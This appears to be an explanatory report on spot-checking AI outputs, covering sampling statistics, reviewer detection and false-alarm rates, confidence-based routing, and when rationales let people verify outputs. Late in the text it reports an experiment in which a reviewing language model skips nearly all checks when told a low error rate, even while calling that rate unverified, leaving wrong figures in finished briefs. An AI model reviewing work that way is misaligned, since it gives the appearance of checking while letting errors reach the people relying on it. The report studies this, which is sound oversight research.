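# Spot-checking AI outputs with rationales and error taxonomies

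## What spot-checking is and what the reviewer sees

In spot-checking, a person reviews a chosen part of an AI system's outputs to correct errors and judge whether the whole batch is fit for use. The outputs may be labels, facts extracted from documents, translations, draft messages or code. Many systems attach a rationale, a short text or marking meant to help the reviewer judge the output. Some also attach a tag from a taxonomy, a defined list of error types or of features that make an input hard.

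The practice began in manufacturing. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularized the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Because testing a bullet destroys it, the military could not test them all, but testing none risked failures in battle. Dodge proposed testing a random sample from each lot and using the results to accept or reject the whole lot.

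Translation buyers face a milder form of the same problem. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, advise reviewing an entire text because errors do not spread evenly through it, but concede that nobody has the resources to do so. Dataset builders check human annotation in a similar way. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, strongly recommend inspecting a subset of any finished dataset, since even widely used ones contain many wrong labels. They cite error estimates of 6.1% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for recognizing names in text, and 23.9% for TACRED, which is used for extracting relations between entities. Language models now often do the annotation, and the people who used to label the data check their output.

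### One complaint with a wrong label

Suppose a company has a language model sort 10,000 customer complaints into categories. For each complaint the model produces a label, a one-sentence rationale and a tag naming a difficult feature of the text. Of the labels, 2% are wrong, which makes 200, though nobody at the company knows the figure. A reviewer opens 300 items at random. An item is one output that a person can check by itself, together with the input it answers. Here is one of the 200:

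| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Complaint | "You didn't charge me twice this month, which makes a change. You charged me for a plan I cancelled in March." |
| Label | Duplicate charge |
| Rationale | "The customer describes being charged twice and indicates that this has happened before." |
| Tag | Negation |

The correct label is "charge after cancellation". The rationale is plausible because it is partly true. "Makes a change" does imply earlier double charges, and the words "charge me twice" do appear in the complaint, but the rationale leaves out the word "didn't".

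A careful reviewer reads the complaint and picks a category from the company's codebook, the document that defines each label, before she looks at the model's label. She finds that the two labels differ and rereads the complaint to see which is right. Using the tag, she finds the word "didn't", which confirms her choice. She marks the model's label wrong, enters the correct one and notes the reason. A hurried reviewer may instead start with the label and the rationale. She then reads the complaint expecting a double charge, notices "charge me twice", and accepts the item. That would be overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output because the AI produced or supported it.

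Published workflows follow the careful version fairly closely. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, language models proposed tags for each paper, and the researchers checked every tag against the source text and the tag's codebook definition. A passing mention of a topic was not enough to keep a tag. The researchers also looked for concerns the proposed tags missed, documented each correction and the reason for it, and settled ambiguous cases by discussion. They did this for all 257 papers, so it was a full review, but the work on each item is the same in a spot-check.

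The design of the screen can push a reviewer toward one habit or the other. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that shows reviewers a first model's candidate labels and highlights the claims to check. Reviewers must select a label from the full list instead of just approving or rejecting the suggestion. This rule is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. A reviewer choosing from a list would at least see "charge after cancellation" as an option for the cancelled-plan complaint.

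*LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for annotating fictional characters, has a simpler screen. The reviewer sees a randomly selected annotation beside the passage it came from and marks it correct, questionable or incorrect. In the worked example, a researcher judged 100 annotations and rated 95 correct, 4 questionable and 1 incorrect. These scores do not cover omissions, because if the model overlooked a character's action, there is no annotation to review. The complaint task does not have this problem because every complaint receives exactly one label, but the problem occurs whenever a model extracts facts from a document and the reviewer sees only those facts.

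The reviewer also needs to know enough to judge the output. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, distinguish auditing an output from auditing the process behind it, and point out that both require prior knowledge of the task. A reviewer can check a complaint label using the complaint and the codebook, without knowing how the model reached its answer. To check a statistical analysis, she may also have to inspect the code and the assumptions, which requires some training in statistics and programming.

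### Kinds of rationale

The sentence attached to the cancelled-plan complaint is a justification, meaning a rationale offered in support of the output. A model's chain of reasoning also counts as a justification, but only if the interface shows it to the reviewer.

A source passage is the part of the original text that the output should be based on, shown without a verdict so that the reviewer draws her own conclusion. For this complaint, it would be the second sentence, "You charged me for a plan I cancelled in March". This saves little effort on a text of two sentences, but it could save most of the reading on a forty-page contract, provided the passage is the right one.

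A two-sided rationale gives reasons both for and against the output. It might cite the phrase "charge me twice" in favor of "duplicate charge" and the preceding "didn't" against it. A critique, usually written by a second model, points out only suspected errors. It might read, "The customer denies a double charge; check the label." Either would draw the reviewer's attention to the denial. Either could also be mistaken, and a critique of a correct label might lead her to reject the label.

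A rationale can be a set of words and phrases marked in the input rather than a sentence, as in *LIME-LLM* (2026), a work on explaining text classifiers. The researchers had language models mark thousands of examples, then used light spot-checking to remove incoherent or diffuse rationales, so the rationales were themselves the output under review.

Two properties of rationales matter later in this report. Verifiability is how well a rationale lets a reader tell a correct output from a wrong one, and faithfulness is whether it reports what actually led the model to its output.

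### Two kinds of taxonomy

The tag "negation" describes the complaint. It comes from a phenomenon taxonomy, a defined list of features that make an input hard, such as negation or sarcasm. Here the tag is correct even though the label is wrong. Most complaints containing a negation may well be labeled correctly, so the reviewer can use the tag only as a sign that an error is more likely.

An error taxonomy lists the ways an output can be wrong, often with severity levels. For the complaint labels, it might contain "wrong category", "category too broad" and "label rests on a passing mention". The reviewer who corrects the cancelled-plan item would record "wrong category", and might add the severity level "major" if the label sends the customer to a team that cannot stop the charge.

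Translation has the most developed error taxonomies. SAE International's *Translation Quality Metric* (2001), known as J2450, covers automotive service information and applies to both human and machine translation. It does not measure errors of style, so SAE International calls it unsuitable for marketing literature. The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which Lommel and colleagues maintain, have seven top-level dimensions with narrower error types beneath them. "Accuracy", for example, contains addition, mistranslation and omission. *CHORUS* (2026), a study of AI tools for professional translators, states that evaluation without explicit error analysis can mislead, especially for strong translation systems whose differences are subtle.

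### Detection, false alarms and accuracy

Three rates describe what a reviewer does with the items she opens. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs, among those reviewed, that she marks as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs, among those reviewed, that she marks as wrong. The acceptance rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that she marks as correct. Let her detection rate be 60% and her false alarm rate 5%. A random sample of 300 complaints will then contain, on average, 6 wrong labels and 294 correct ones, and her marks will fall as follows (the fractions are averages over many such samples):

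| | Marked wrong | Marked correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Correct labels | 14.7 | 279.3 | 294 |
| All reviewed | 18.3 | 281.7 | 300 |

Her acceptance rate is 93.9%. Only about one in five of the labels she marks as wrong is in fact wrong. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so she marks more correct labels than wrong ones, even though she marks only 5% of the correct labels and a much larger share of the wrong ones.

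The share of items the reviewer judges correctly is a poor summary of her work, because someone who catches no errors can score higher. She judges 94.3% of items correctly, while a colleague who accepts every label without reading it would score 98%. The colleague's score rises with the accuracy of the AI system. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a model that is right on 90% of questions, where a rater who blindly accepts every answer reaches 90% accuracy and detects no errors.

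Zhu and colleagues respond by giving wrong answers the same weight as correct ones. The simplest way to do this is to average the detection rate and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts. The reviewer of the complaints then gets 77.5%, the mean of 60% and 95%, while her colleague gets 50%, the mean of 0% and 100%. This average ranks the two sensibly but doesn't show which kind of mistake each makes, so an experiment on reviewers is much easier to interpret when it reports detection and false alarms separately.

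### From opening an item to catching its error

A reviewer catches an error only if she opens the item and then recognizes that the output is wrong. For any given error, therefore,

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{item opened}) \times \text{detection rate}.$$

In the complaint example, the reviewer opens 300 of 10,000 items, so each item has a 3% chance of being opened. The reviewer recognizes 60% of the wrong labels they open, so the chance of catching any given wrong label is 1.8%. Of the 200 wrong labels, the reviewer catches 3.6 on average and leaves 196.4 in place. A perfect reviewer would catch 6 on average from the same 300 items.

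If the reviewer opens every output, the first factor rises to 1, but the second stays the same at best. Even if it does, the reviewer would catch 120 of the 200 errors, miss 80, and raise 490 false alarms. Factories encountered this problem long ago. *Inspection Procedures*, part of the quality control handbook of the American telephone manufacturer Western Electric, warns of "inspection fatigue" and notes that products that have passed 100% inspection sometimes contain a surprising number of defects.

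Raising one of the two factors can also lower the other. Suppose half the wrong labels are obvious and half are subtle, and the reviewer detects 90% of the obvious ones she opens and 30% of the subtle ones. Her average detection rate is 60%. If the company selects items that carry difficult tags and the errors among them are all subtle, her rate falls to 30%, although she is as skilled and careful as before. A selection rule that doubled the chance of opening those errors would only make up for this loss.

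### Correcting items and judging the batch

A company may check outputs to repair individual ones or to decide what to do with all of them. Western Electric assigned these two jobs to different departments. When a process needed sorting to reach acceptable quality, the shop that made the product went through it and removed the defective pieces. A separate inspection department then took a sample and decided whether to pass the lot. According to the company's handbook, this arrangement was meant to keep the makers responsible for quality and give them an incentive to improve the process until sorting became unnecessary.

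Checking 300 complaints does almost nothing to correct the batch. If the reviewer fixes every error she catches and adds none, the share of wrong labels falls from 2% to 1.96%. But she may well add errors, because a false alarm can lead her to replace a correct label. On average she catches 3.6 errors and raises 14.7 false alarms. If she changed the label each time and nobody checked her changes, the batch would end up with about 211 wrong labels, 11 more than it started with.

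Judging the batch is a more realistic aim for 300 items, because the sample represents the 9,700 complaints that nobody opens. The reviewer's mistakes can then lead to the wrong decision about the whole batch. Suppose the company rejects any batch with more than 3% wrong labels. Her raw marks give an estimate of 6.1%, so the company rejects a batch that meets its standard. If a colleague checks her marks and removes the false alarms, the estimate drops to 1.2% and the company accepts the batch. But the colleague sees only what she marked and cannot restore the errors she missed, so a batch with 4% wrong labels would get an estimate of 2.4% on average and also be accepted.

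The two aims also call for different samples. To correct as many items as possible, the company should open those most likely to be wrong, and software that flags suspicious labels can help find them. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, caution that such a sample may give a biased error rate, and they prefer random sampling for estimating quality. If the reviewer opened only complaints tagged "negation", she might correct more labels in an afternoon but would learn little about the complaints without that tag.

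## Choosing which items to check and what the sample proves

The reviewer's findings in her 300 complaints are evidence about the 9,700 she never opens. The strength of that evidence depends on how many items she checks, her detection and false-alarm rates, and how the company chose the 300.

### The chance of finding at least one error

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *n* the number of items in a random sample. A randomly chosen item leads to a caught error only if its output is wrong and the reviewer recognizes this, which has probability *pd*. With probability 1 − *pd* the item leads to nothing. If the items are independent of one another, all *n* lead to nothing with probability (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, and therefore

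$$P(\text{at least one error caught}) = 1 - (1 - pd)^n.$$

For the complaints, *pd* is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, so the chance of catching at least one error in 300 items is about 97%. But she catches only about 1.8% of all the errors. A spot-check can therefore be almost certain to reveal that a batch contains errors and still miss nearly all of them.

The chance of catching at least one error drops quickly when errors are rare. Suppose that one label in 1,000 is wrong in a way that does serious harm, for example by filing a report of a dangerous product under general feedback. The batch then contains ten such labels, and the reviewer has about a 16% chance of catching at least one. Even if she recognized every error she saw, her chance would be only 26%. With a detection rate of 60%, she would need to check almost 5,000 items to reach 95% according to the formula. The true figure is nearer 4,300,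 because the batch is finite and she never checks the same complaint twice, but that is still over two fifths of the batch.

Veterinarians routinely do this calculation. In *Use of trachea-bronchial swab qPCR testing to confirm Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae seropositivity*, researchers looked for a lung infection on a farm with 6,000 pigs. They assumed that at most 2.5% of the animals carried it and that their test would detect 75% of the carriers. The formula above gives 159 animals for a 95% chance of at least one positive result, and the researchers sampled 162, 18 from each of nine age groups. A negative result in such a survey doesn't prove that the infection is absent, because certainty would require a perfect test on every animal, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

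### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that the reviewer finds no errors at all. The company would like to know the highest error rate that is still compatible with this result. For a reviewer who misses nothing, a clean sample has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of a side effect for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers it. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the sample size, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 checked items contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. If more than 1% of the labels were wrong, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would contain no errors. The 1%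 is a bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but advises readers to check first how thorough the search for side effects was. In a spot-check, the equivalent of thoroughness is the detection rate, *d*, which is the share of errors the reviewer catches. Replacing *p* with *pd* in the derivation gives a bound of 3/(*nd*), so for a reviewer who detects 60% of errors, the bound rises from 1% to 1.7%. If the errors in the batch are mostly subtle ones, of which she detects 30%, it rises to 3.3%. That is above the company's limit of 3%, so finding no errors in 300 items would not be enough to accept the batch.

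All of this assumes that somebody confirms each flag. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer would flag about 15 labels as wrong in a flawless batch, and she would almost never have zero flags before confirmation.

It is easy to read too much into a small sample with no errors. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes how two experts checked a language model's decisions about facts taken from clinical trial protocols. They confirmed 35 of the model's 40 least confident decisions and all 24 of a further set chosen at random. The researchers took these results as a sign that their method was about as accurate as fully manual double annotation. But even if the experts made no mistakes, 24 correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 12%. That is about the error rate among the low-confidence decisions (5 of 40), so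 the random sample is too small to show that ordinary decisions were more accurate.

The formulas also need independent items, and AI outputs often come in clusters. If a model misreads one table in a contract, it may get ten extracted facts wrong at once. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard adjustment, which is to divide the sample size by the design effect

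$$D = 1 + (b - 1)\rho,$$

where *b* is the number of items from each cluster and *ρ* measures how much items in the same cluster resemble each other, from 0 (no more than any other items) to 1 (completely). Suppose a reviewer opens ten facts from each of 30 contracts and *ρ* is 0.2, the value in Stevenson's own example about households in villages. Then *D* is 2.8, and the 300 facts are worth about 107 independent ones. If all are correct, the bound for a perfect reviewer is 2.8% and not 1%. Opening one fact from each of 300 contracts would avoid the loss, at the price of 300 contracts to find one's way around in.

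A reviewer can check items one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough either way, instead of fixing the sample size in advance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tried this in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* on classifiers that may treat two groups of people differently. When the gap between the groups was close to the tolerated limit, the audit often couldn't reach a verdict within a realistic number of queries. A batch with 2.8% wrong labels and a limit of 3% would pose the same problem.

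### Estimating the error rate from unconfirmed flags

If nobody confirms the flags, the company can still correct for the reviewer's mistakes on average. Let *f* be the false alarm rate and *q* the share of items she marks as wrong. Her marks consist of detected errors and false alarms, so

$$q = pd + (1 - p)f, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}.$$

In the complaint example, *q* is 6.1%, three times the true error rate. The correction gives (0.061 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), which is 2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. Evaluators of AI systems have recently adopted it for cases where the reviewer is a language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both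 present it and estimate *d* and *f* from items that people have labeled.

The corrected figure is right on average but very noisy. Its standard error, if *d* and *f* are known exactly, is

$$\frac{1}{d-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

which for the 300 complaints comes to 2.5 percentage points around an estimate of 2%. That is useless for deciding whether a batch meets a limit of 3%. If a colleague instead confirms the reviewer's flags, about 18 of them, and the company divides the share of confirmed errors by the detection rate, the average estimate is again 2% but the standard error falls to about 1 point. To get the same precision from unconfirmed flags, the reviewer would have to open some 1,700 complaints. A second look at 18 items is much the cheaper way.

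Both *d* and *f* are uncertain, and when errors are rare the false alarm rate matters most. If the company believed that *f* was 4% when it was really 5%, the same marks would give an estimate of 3.75%, and it would reject a good batch. If it believed that *f* was 7%, the estimate would be negative. Edwards and colleagues show the same weakness in a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's false alarm rate, which was estimated in a validation study with only 32 women who did not have HIV. Edwards and colleagues add that the rates measured in the validation data must also hold in the main study. This condition is hard to meet with human reviewers, who tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors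 are rare.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *d* and *f* are close together, because the denominator approaches zero. When they are equal, the correction cannot be computed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, ran into this problem with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, so there was nothing to correct, yet human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same conversations. A language model had noted many of the defects in its comments, but the developers had built the gate to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

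### Random, stratified and targeted samples

A simple random sample gives every item the same chance of selection, which makes the formulas easy to use, but the reviewer spends most of the time on correct labels. The company can use that time better if it knows where errors are more likely. Suppose 1,000 of the complaints carry the tag "negation" and 11% of their labels are wrong, against 1% of the other 9,000. That makes 110 wrong labels among the tagged complaints and 90 among the rest, or 200 in all, as before. The table shows what a reviewer who recognizes every error would find, on average, in each of three samples of 300.

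| Sample | Tagged items | Untagged items | Wrong labels found | Raw error rate | Estimate for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 270 | 6 | 2% | 2% |
| Stratified, half from each group | 150 | 150 | 18 | 6% | 2% after weighting |
| Targeted, tagged items only | 300 | 0 | 33 | 11% | none |

In a stratified sample, the company divides the batch into groups, for example by tag, risk score or label category, and draws at random within each. Here the raw error rate of 6% greatly overstates the batch's error rate because half the sample comes from a tenth of the batch, where 11% of the labels are wrong. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the batch corrects this: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. The standard error of the weighted estimate is slightly smaller than that of the random sample, though both are about 0.8 points, so the company finds three times as many wrong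 labels without losing precision. According to Stevenson, stratifying improves precision when outcomes vary little within the groups compared with the differences between them. The gain here is small because most labels in both groups are correct.

The targeted sample finds the most errors, but it leaves the error rate of the whole batch uncertain. If all of the 9,000 untagged complaints were correct, 1.1% of the batch would be wrong. If 5% of them were wrong, the figure would be 5.6%, and the 300 opened items would look the same. To estimate the overall rate, the company also needs a random sample from the rest of the batch. It must also know each item's chance of selection, which it won't if the reviewer opens whatever looks odd to her. Because she may detect a smaller share of the errors in the difficult group, any correction for her mistakes must be made separately for each group before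 the results are weighted.

A sample chosen to include many high-risk items can have a much higher error rate than the corpus it came from. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) scored English machine translations of Pali Buddhist texts by risk and drew a sample of 3,000 that deliberately overrepresented the high-risk ones. A panel of language models judged that 6.9% of the sample contained a major error. After weighting to correct for the overrepresentation, the estimate for the whole corpus was 2.9%. Of the 500 items with the highest risk scores, 28% had a major error, accounting for 140 of the 207 found in the sample. By the panel's verdicts, the risk score was a good guide to where to look, but the panel may miss some of the same errors as the system that produced the translations.

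In American food assistance, state auditors examine a random sample of households each month, which the federal government uses to estimate each state's payment error rate. Some states also use predictive models to choose cases for an extra check before they pay. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how such checks might improve if a language model also flagged specific discrepancies in the files. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags. That figure depends on assumed values, not measurements from a working system: the model flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, 80% of its flags are correct, and a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, compared with ten minutes to search one part of a file without a flag. The simulated model never flags income that an applicant didn't disclose, because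 the file contains no evidence of it. Auditors can still discover this income because they interview households again, so their random sample is needed to estimate how much error the flags miss.

How many items people should review in such a scheme is still a matter of judgment. Mozer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), find no widely adopted method for deciding this. They propose having a language model rate every item and focusing human reviews on the groups of items that need them most.

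### Selecting items by the wording of the rationale

A rationale can help reviewers choose which items to check before anyone reads it. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers said in mathematics lessons and give a short reason for each label. The labels were six instructional moves, such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning. Trained educators had already labeled the same lessons, so the researchers could tell which of the 30,300 model labels were wrong. They then trained simple classifiers to predict from the rationale's wording alone whether the label was correct.

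The best classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.83 on 6,110 labels held back for testing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Rationales for wrong labels contained more hedges such as "might" and "could" and more words such as "think" and "realize", and for most moves they were longer. Rationales for correct labels contained more causal words such as "because", but the difference, 0.18 against 0.12 per 100 words, is too small for a human reader to notice. Easier clues to spot were "verbatim", which appeared more often in rationales for correct "restating" labels, and "clarify" or "rephrase", which appeared more often in rationales for wrong ones, because a teacher who rephrases is not restating.

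The score probably overstates how well the classifier would find errors elsewhere. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that roughly half of the test labels were wrong, and errors are much harder to isolate when they are rare. If a classifier with the same rates screened the 10,000 complaints, it would flag between about 1,600 and 2,500 of them, depending on whether the published figures refer to wrong labels or correct ones, which Ahtisham and colleagues leave unclear. Between 7% and 10% of the flagged labels would be wrong. That is higher than the 2% error rate across all the complaints, so the flagged labels would make a useful stratum, but most of them would be correct. The researchers also split the data at random by label, so rationales about the same utterance could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have made the task easier.

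Performance also varied. The F1 score fell to 0.75 on labels from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and a classifier trained only on "pressing for reasoning" reached just 0.48. Ahtisham and colleagues warn that as models become more fluent, their rationales for wrong labels will resemble those for correct ones, which may make the method less effective. The models they used date from 2025, and newer models' rationales may already be harder to tell apart. The rationale for the cancelled-plan complaint uses "describes" and "indicates" and contains no hedge.

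### Selecting items by the model's own score

A more common rule sends outputs to a reviewer when the model's confidence score is low. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how small changes to an organization's set-up affect such a rule. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics under eight configurations, which varied details such as the examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy against human coding ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that flagged every output with a confidence score below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs to reviewers, depending on the configuration.

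The default configuration flagged 36.0% of outputs. Accuracy was 83.6% among the unflagged outputs and 69.6% overall, so the flagged third must have contained about two thirds of the labels that differed from the human coding. When the model reasoned step by step first, almost every score was close to 1 and the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs. Even if all the flagged labels had been wrong, they would have made up less than 3% of the errors. Yorke cautions that her software may have read the score before the final answer, so this result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. Still, the two configurations show that having a person review the uncertain cases can mean a substantial check or almost none. Yorke didn't observe any human reviewers, so the experiment covers only which outputs would reach them.

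Reviewers can also check the items on which configurations disagree, but they will miss the errors that all configurations share. The eight configurations disagreed on 291 questions. On another 191, they all gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label. Reviewers who checked only the disputed questions would have missed those 191, which made up more than half of the default configuration's apparent errors (some of which may be the coders' mistakes). Dropping disputed items can also distort measured accuracy. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all configurations agreed, the default's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed.

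### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check an item at all depends on what an error costs. If a full check costs *k* minutes and an error that escapes costs *c* minutes to deal with later, checking pays when

$$p \times c > k, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{k}{c}.$$

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses the example of a check that takes 27 minutes and a missed error that wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. The break-even error rate is 27/600, or 4.5%, if the check finds every error. A reviewer who catches only 60% of errors prevents only 60% of the loss, so her break-even rate is 7.5%, and false alarms raise it further.

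The rule works best when applied to each group separately. Suppose checking a complaint takes two minutes and a wrong label wastes an hour of the company's time. If checking catches 60% of wrong labels, the break-even error rate is 5.6%. With 2% of labels wrong overall, checking every complaint would be a waste, but the thousand tagged "negation" have an error rate of 11% and are worth checking in full. For the other 9,000, a random sample is enough to check that their error rate stays near 1%.

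Lijo also considers a reviewer who can choose how long to look. In his model, *V* minutes of checking reveal an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one, and repairing it takes *R* minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to *κ*/(*c* − *R*). With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, that is 0.85%. This threshold does not depend on the AI system's error rate, so a better system shortens the checking but leaves just as many errors in the finished work, until the system is good enough that nobody should check it. By the rule of three, showing that it is good enough takes about 3/*q* audited drafts with no errors for a tolerable error rate *q*: 352 drafts for 0.85%, or about 67 for 4.5%.

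Lijo tested parts of this on AI reviewers rather than people. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs that each gave nine financial figures on three companies. Some briefs contained one seeded error. The model could look up lines in the companies' accounts, and it was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When Lijo told it truthfully that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, just above break-even, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upward it always did. It almost never checked only some of the lines, even though a single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors.

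In another part of the test, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewing model that the error rate was 3%. The model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When its instructions included the true rate, no finished brief contained a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Every missed error came from a review in which the model had not looked up a line that would have exposed it. The model was following prices written into its prompt, so the result is evidence about automated checking pipelines but weak evidence about how a tired or trusting person would behave.

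A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote the briefs, and apart from the seeded errors it made no mistakes in 140 of them. By the rule of three, its error rate is probably below 2.1%, well under the break-even rate of 4.5%. Lijo concedes that the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they amount to fewer than 140 independent items. A company would have had to audit the drafts to learn that, at these prices, it could skip the review.

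## When a rationale lets a reviewer verify an output

The break-even rule takes the effort of checking an output as given, but a rationale can change that effort. A good rationale may spare the reviewer from working out the answer herself, while a poor one takes time to read and leaves her no more certain of the answer.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps a person decide whether to follow an AI system's advice only to the extent that it lets her verify that the advice is correct. They think it matters much less whether the explanation is easy to understand or describes how the system reached its answer. They measure success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. They also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation the system provides.

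### Mazes and risk scores

Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way through. Without a rationale, the reviewer can only trust the answer or search the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can follow it from entrance to exit and check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where anyone can check a proposed solution quickly but nobody knows a fast general method of finding one.

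A single step in a proof can work the same way. For example, the rationale "101 × 103 = 10,403" lets a reviewer verify with one multiplication that 10,403 is not a prime number. Without it, a reviewer who tried the primes in order would need 26 divisions to find the factor 101.

Such checks can often confirm an answer but not refute it. If the path crosses a wall, the rationale is bad, but the maze may still have another way through. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, even a valid path to one of them doesn't show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would do well if they saw the shortest path to each exit, though they would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

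Where verification is easy, even a very inaccurate system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that classifies images correctly only 10% of the time but always lets the user see whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the correct 10% and classify the rest herself, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Suppose a court receives a prediction that a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rationale lists his age, three previous arrests and unemployment. The judge can check each factor against the file, and all of them may be accurate, but many people with the same record are never arrested again. Fok and Weld make the same point with two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The outcome depends partly on things that neither the reviewer nor the system can observe, so no rationale could let a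 reviewer verify the prediction when it is made.

Most outputs in a spot-check lie between these cases, and the form of the rationale doesn't determine where. Fok and Weld give two examples of highlighted text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace settles the question of where he was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The complaint about the cancelled plan resembles the film review, because the words "charge me twice" support the wrong label and only the rest of the text shows why it is wrong.

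Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, including mazes and trivia questions, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. The team did better in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, so did teams that saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had appeared, and the category is loosely defined. For example, two of the studies used multiple-choice questions with long texts, and Fok and Weld counted a written rationale as unverifiable in one and an interactive rationale as verifiable in the other.

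Verifiability is also a matter of degree. Fok and Weld suggest that a path covering 90% of the route would probably still save enough work to be useful. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found in five maze experiments with 731 people that overreliance depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were.

### Rationales that help without verifying

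A rationale can show that the system misread the question. If someone asks which of two drugs is safer for children and the rationale compares their side effects in adults, she has good reason to distrust the answer, though she still doesn't know which drug is safer. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen, and give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They think such cases are rare, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. The answer may also be right despite the bad reason, so the person has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time.

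The point about time is weaker in a spot-check, where the reviewer has many items and wants to know which deserve a close look. Suppose 40% of the wrong complaint labels and 1% of the correct ones come with a rationale that plainly misreads the complaint. In the batch of 10,000, that makes 80 wrong labels and 98 correct ones, so a visible misreading raises the chance that the label is wrong from 2% to 45%. That is far from verifying the label, but the reviewer can use it to decide which items to check more carefully.

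In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) object to the theory itself and value an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions. An explanation computed from the input and the system's answer gives an ideal reasoner no new information, because she could extract everything relevant from the input herself. If explanations help real people, they do so because people fail to use all the information in front of them. An explanation can correct this without revealing the right answer. Even a general statement of the system's accuracy, which doesn't verify any single output, might prompt people to rely more on what they know.

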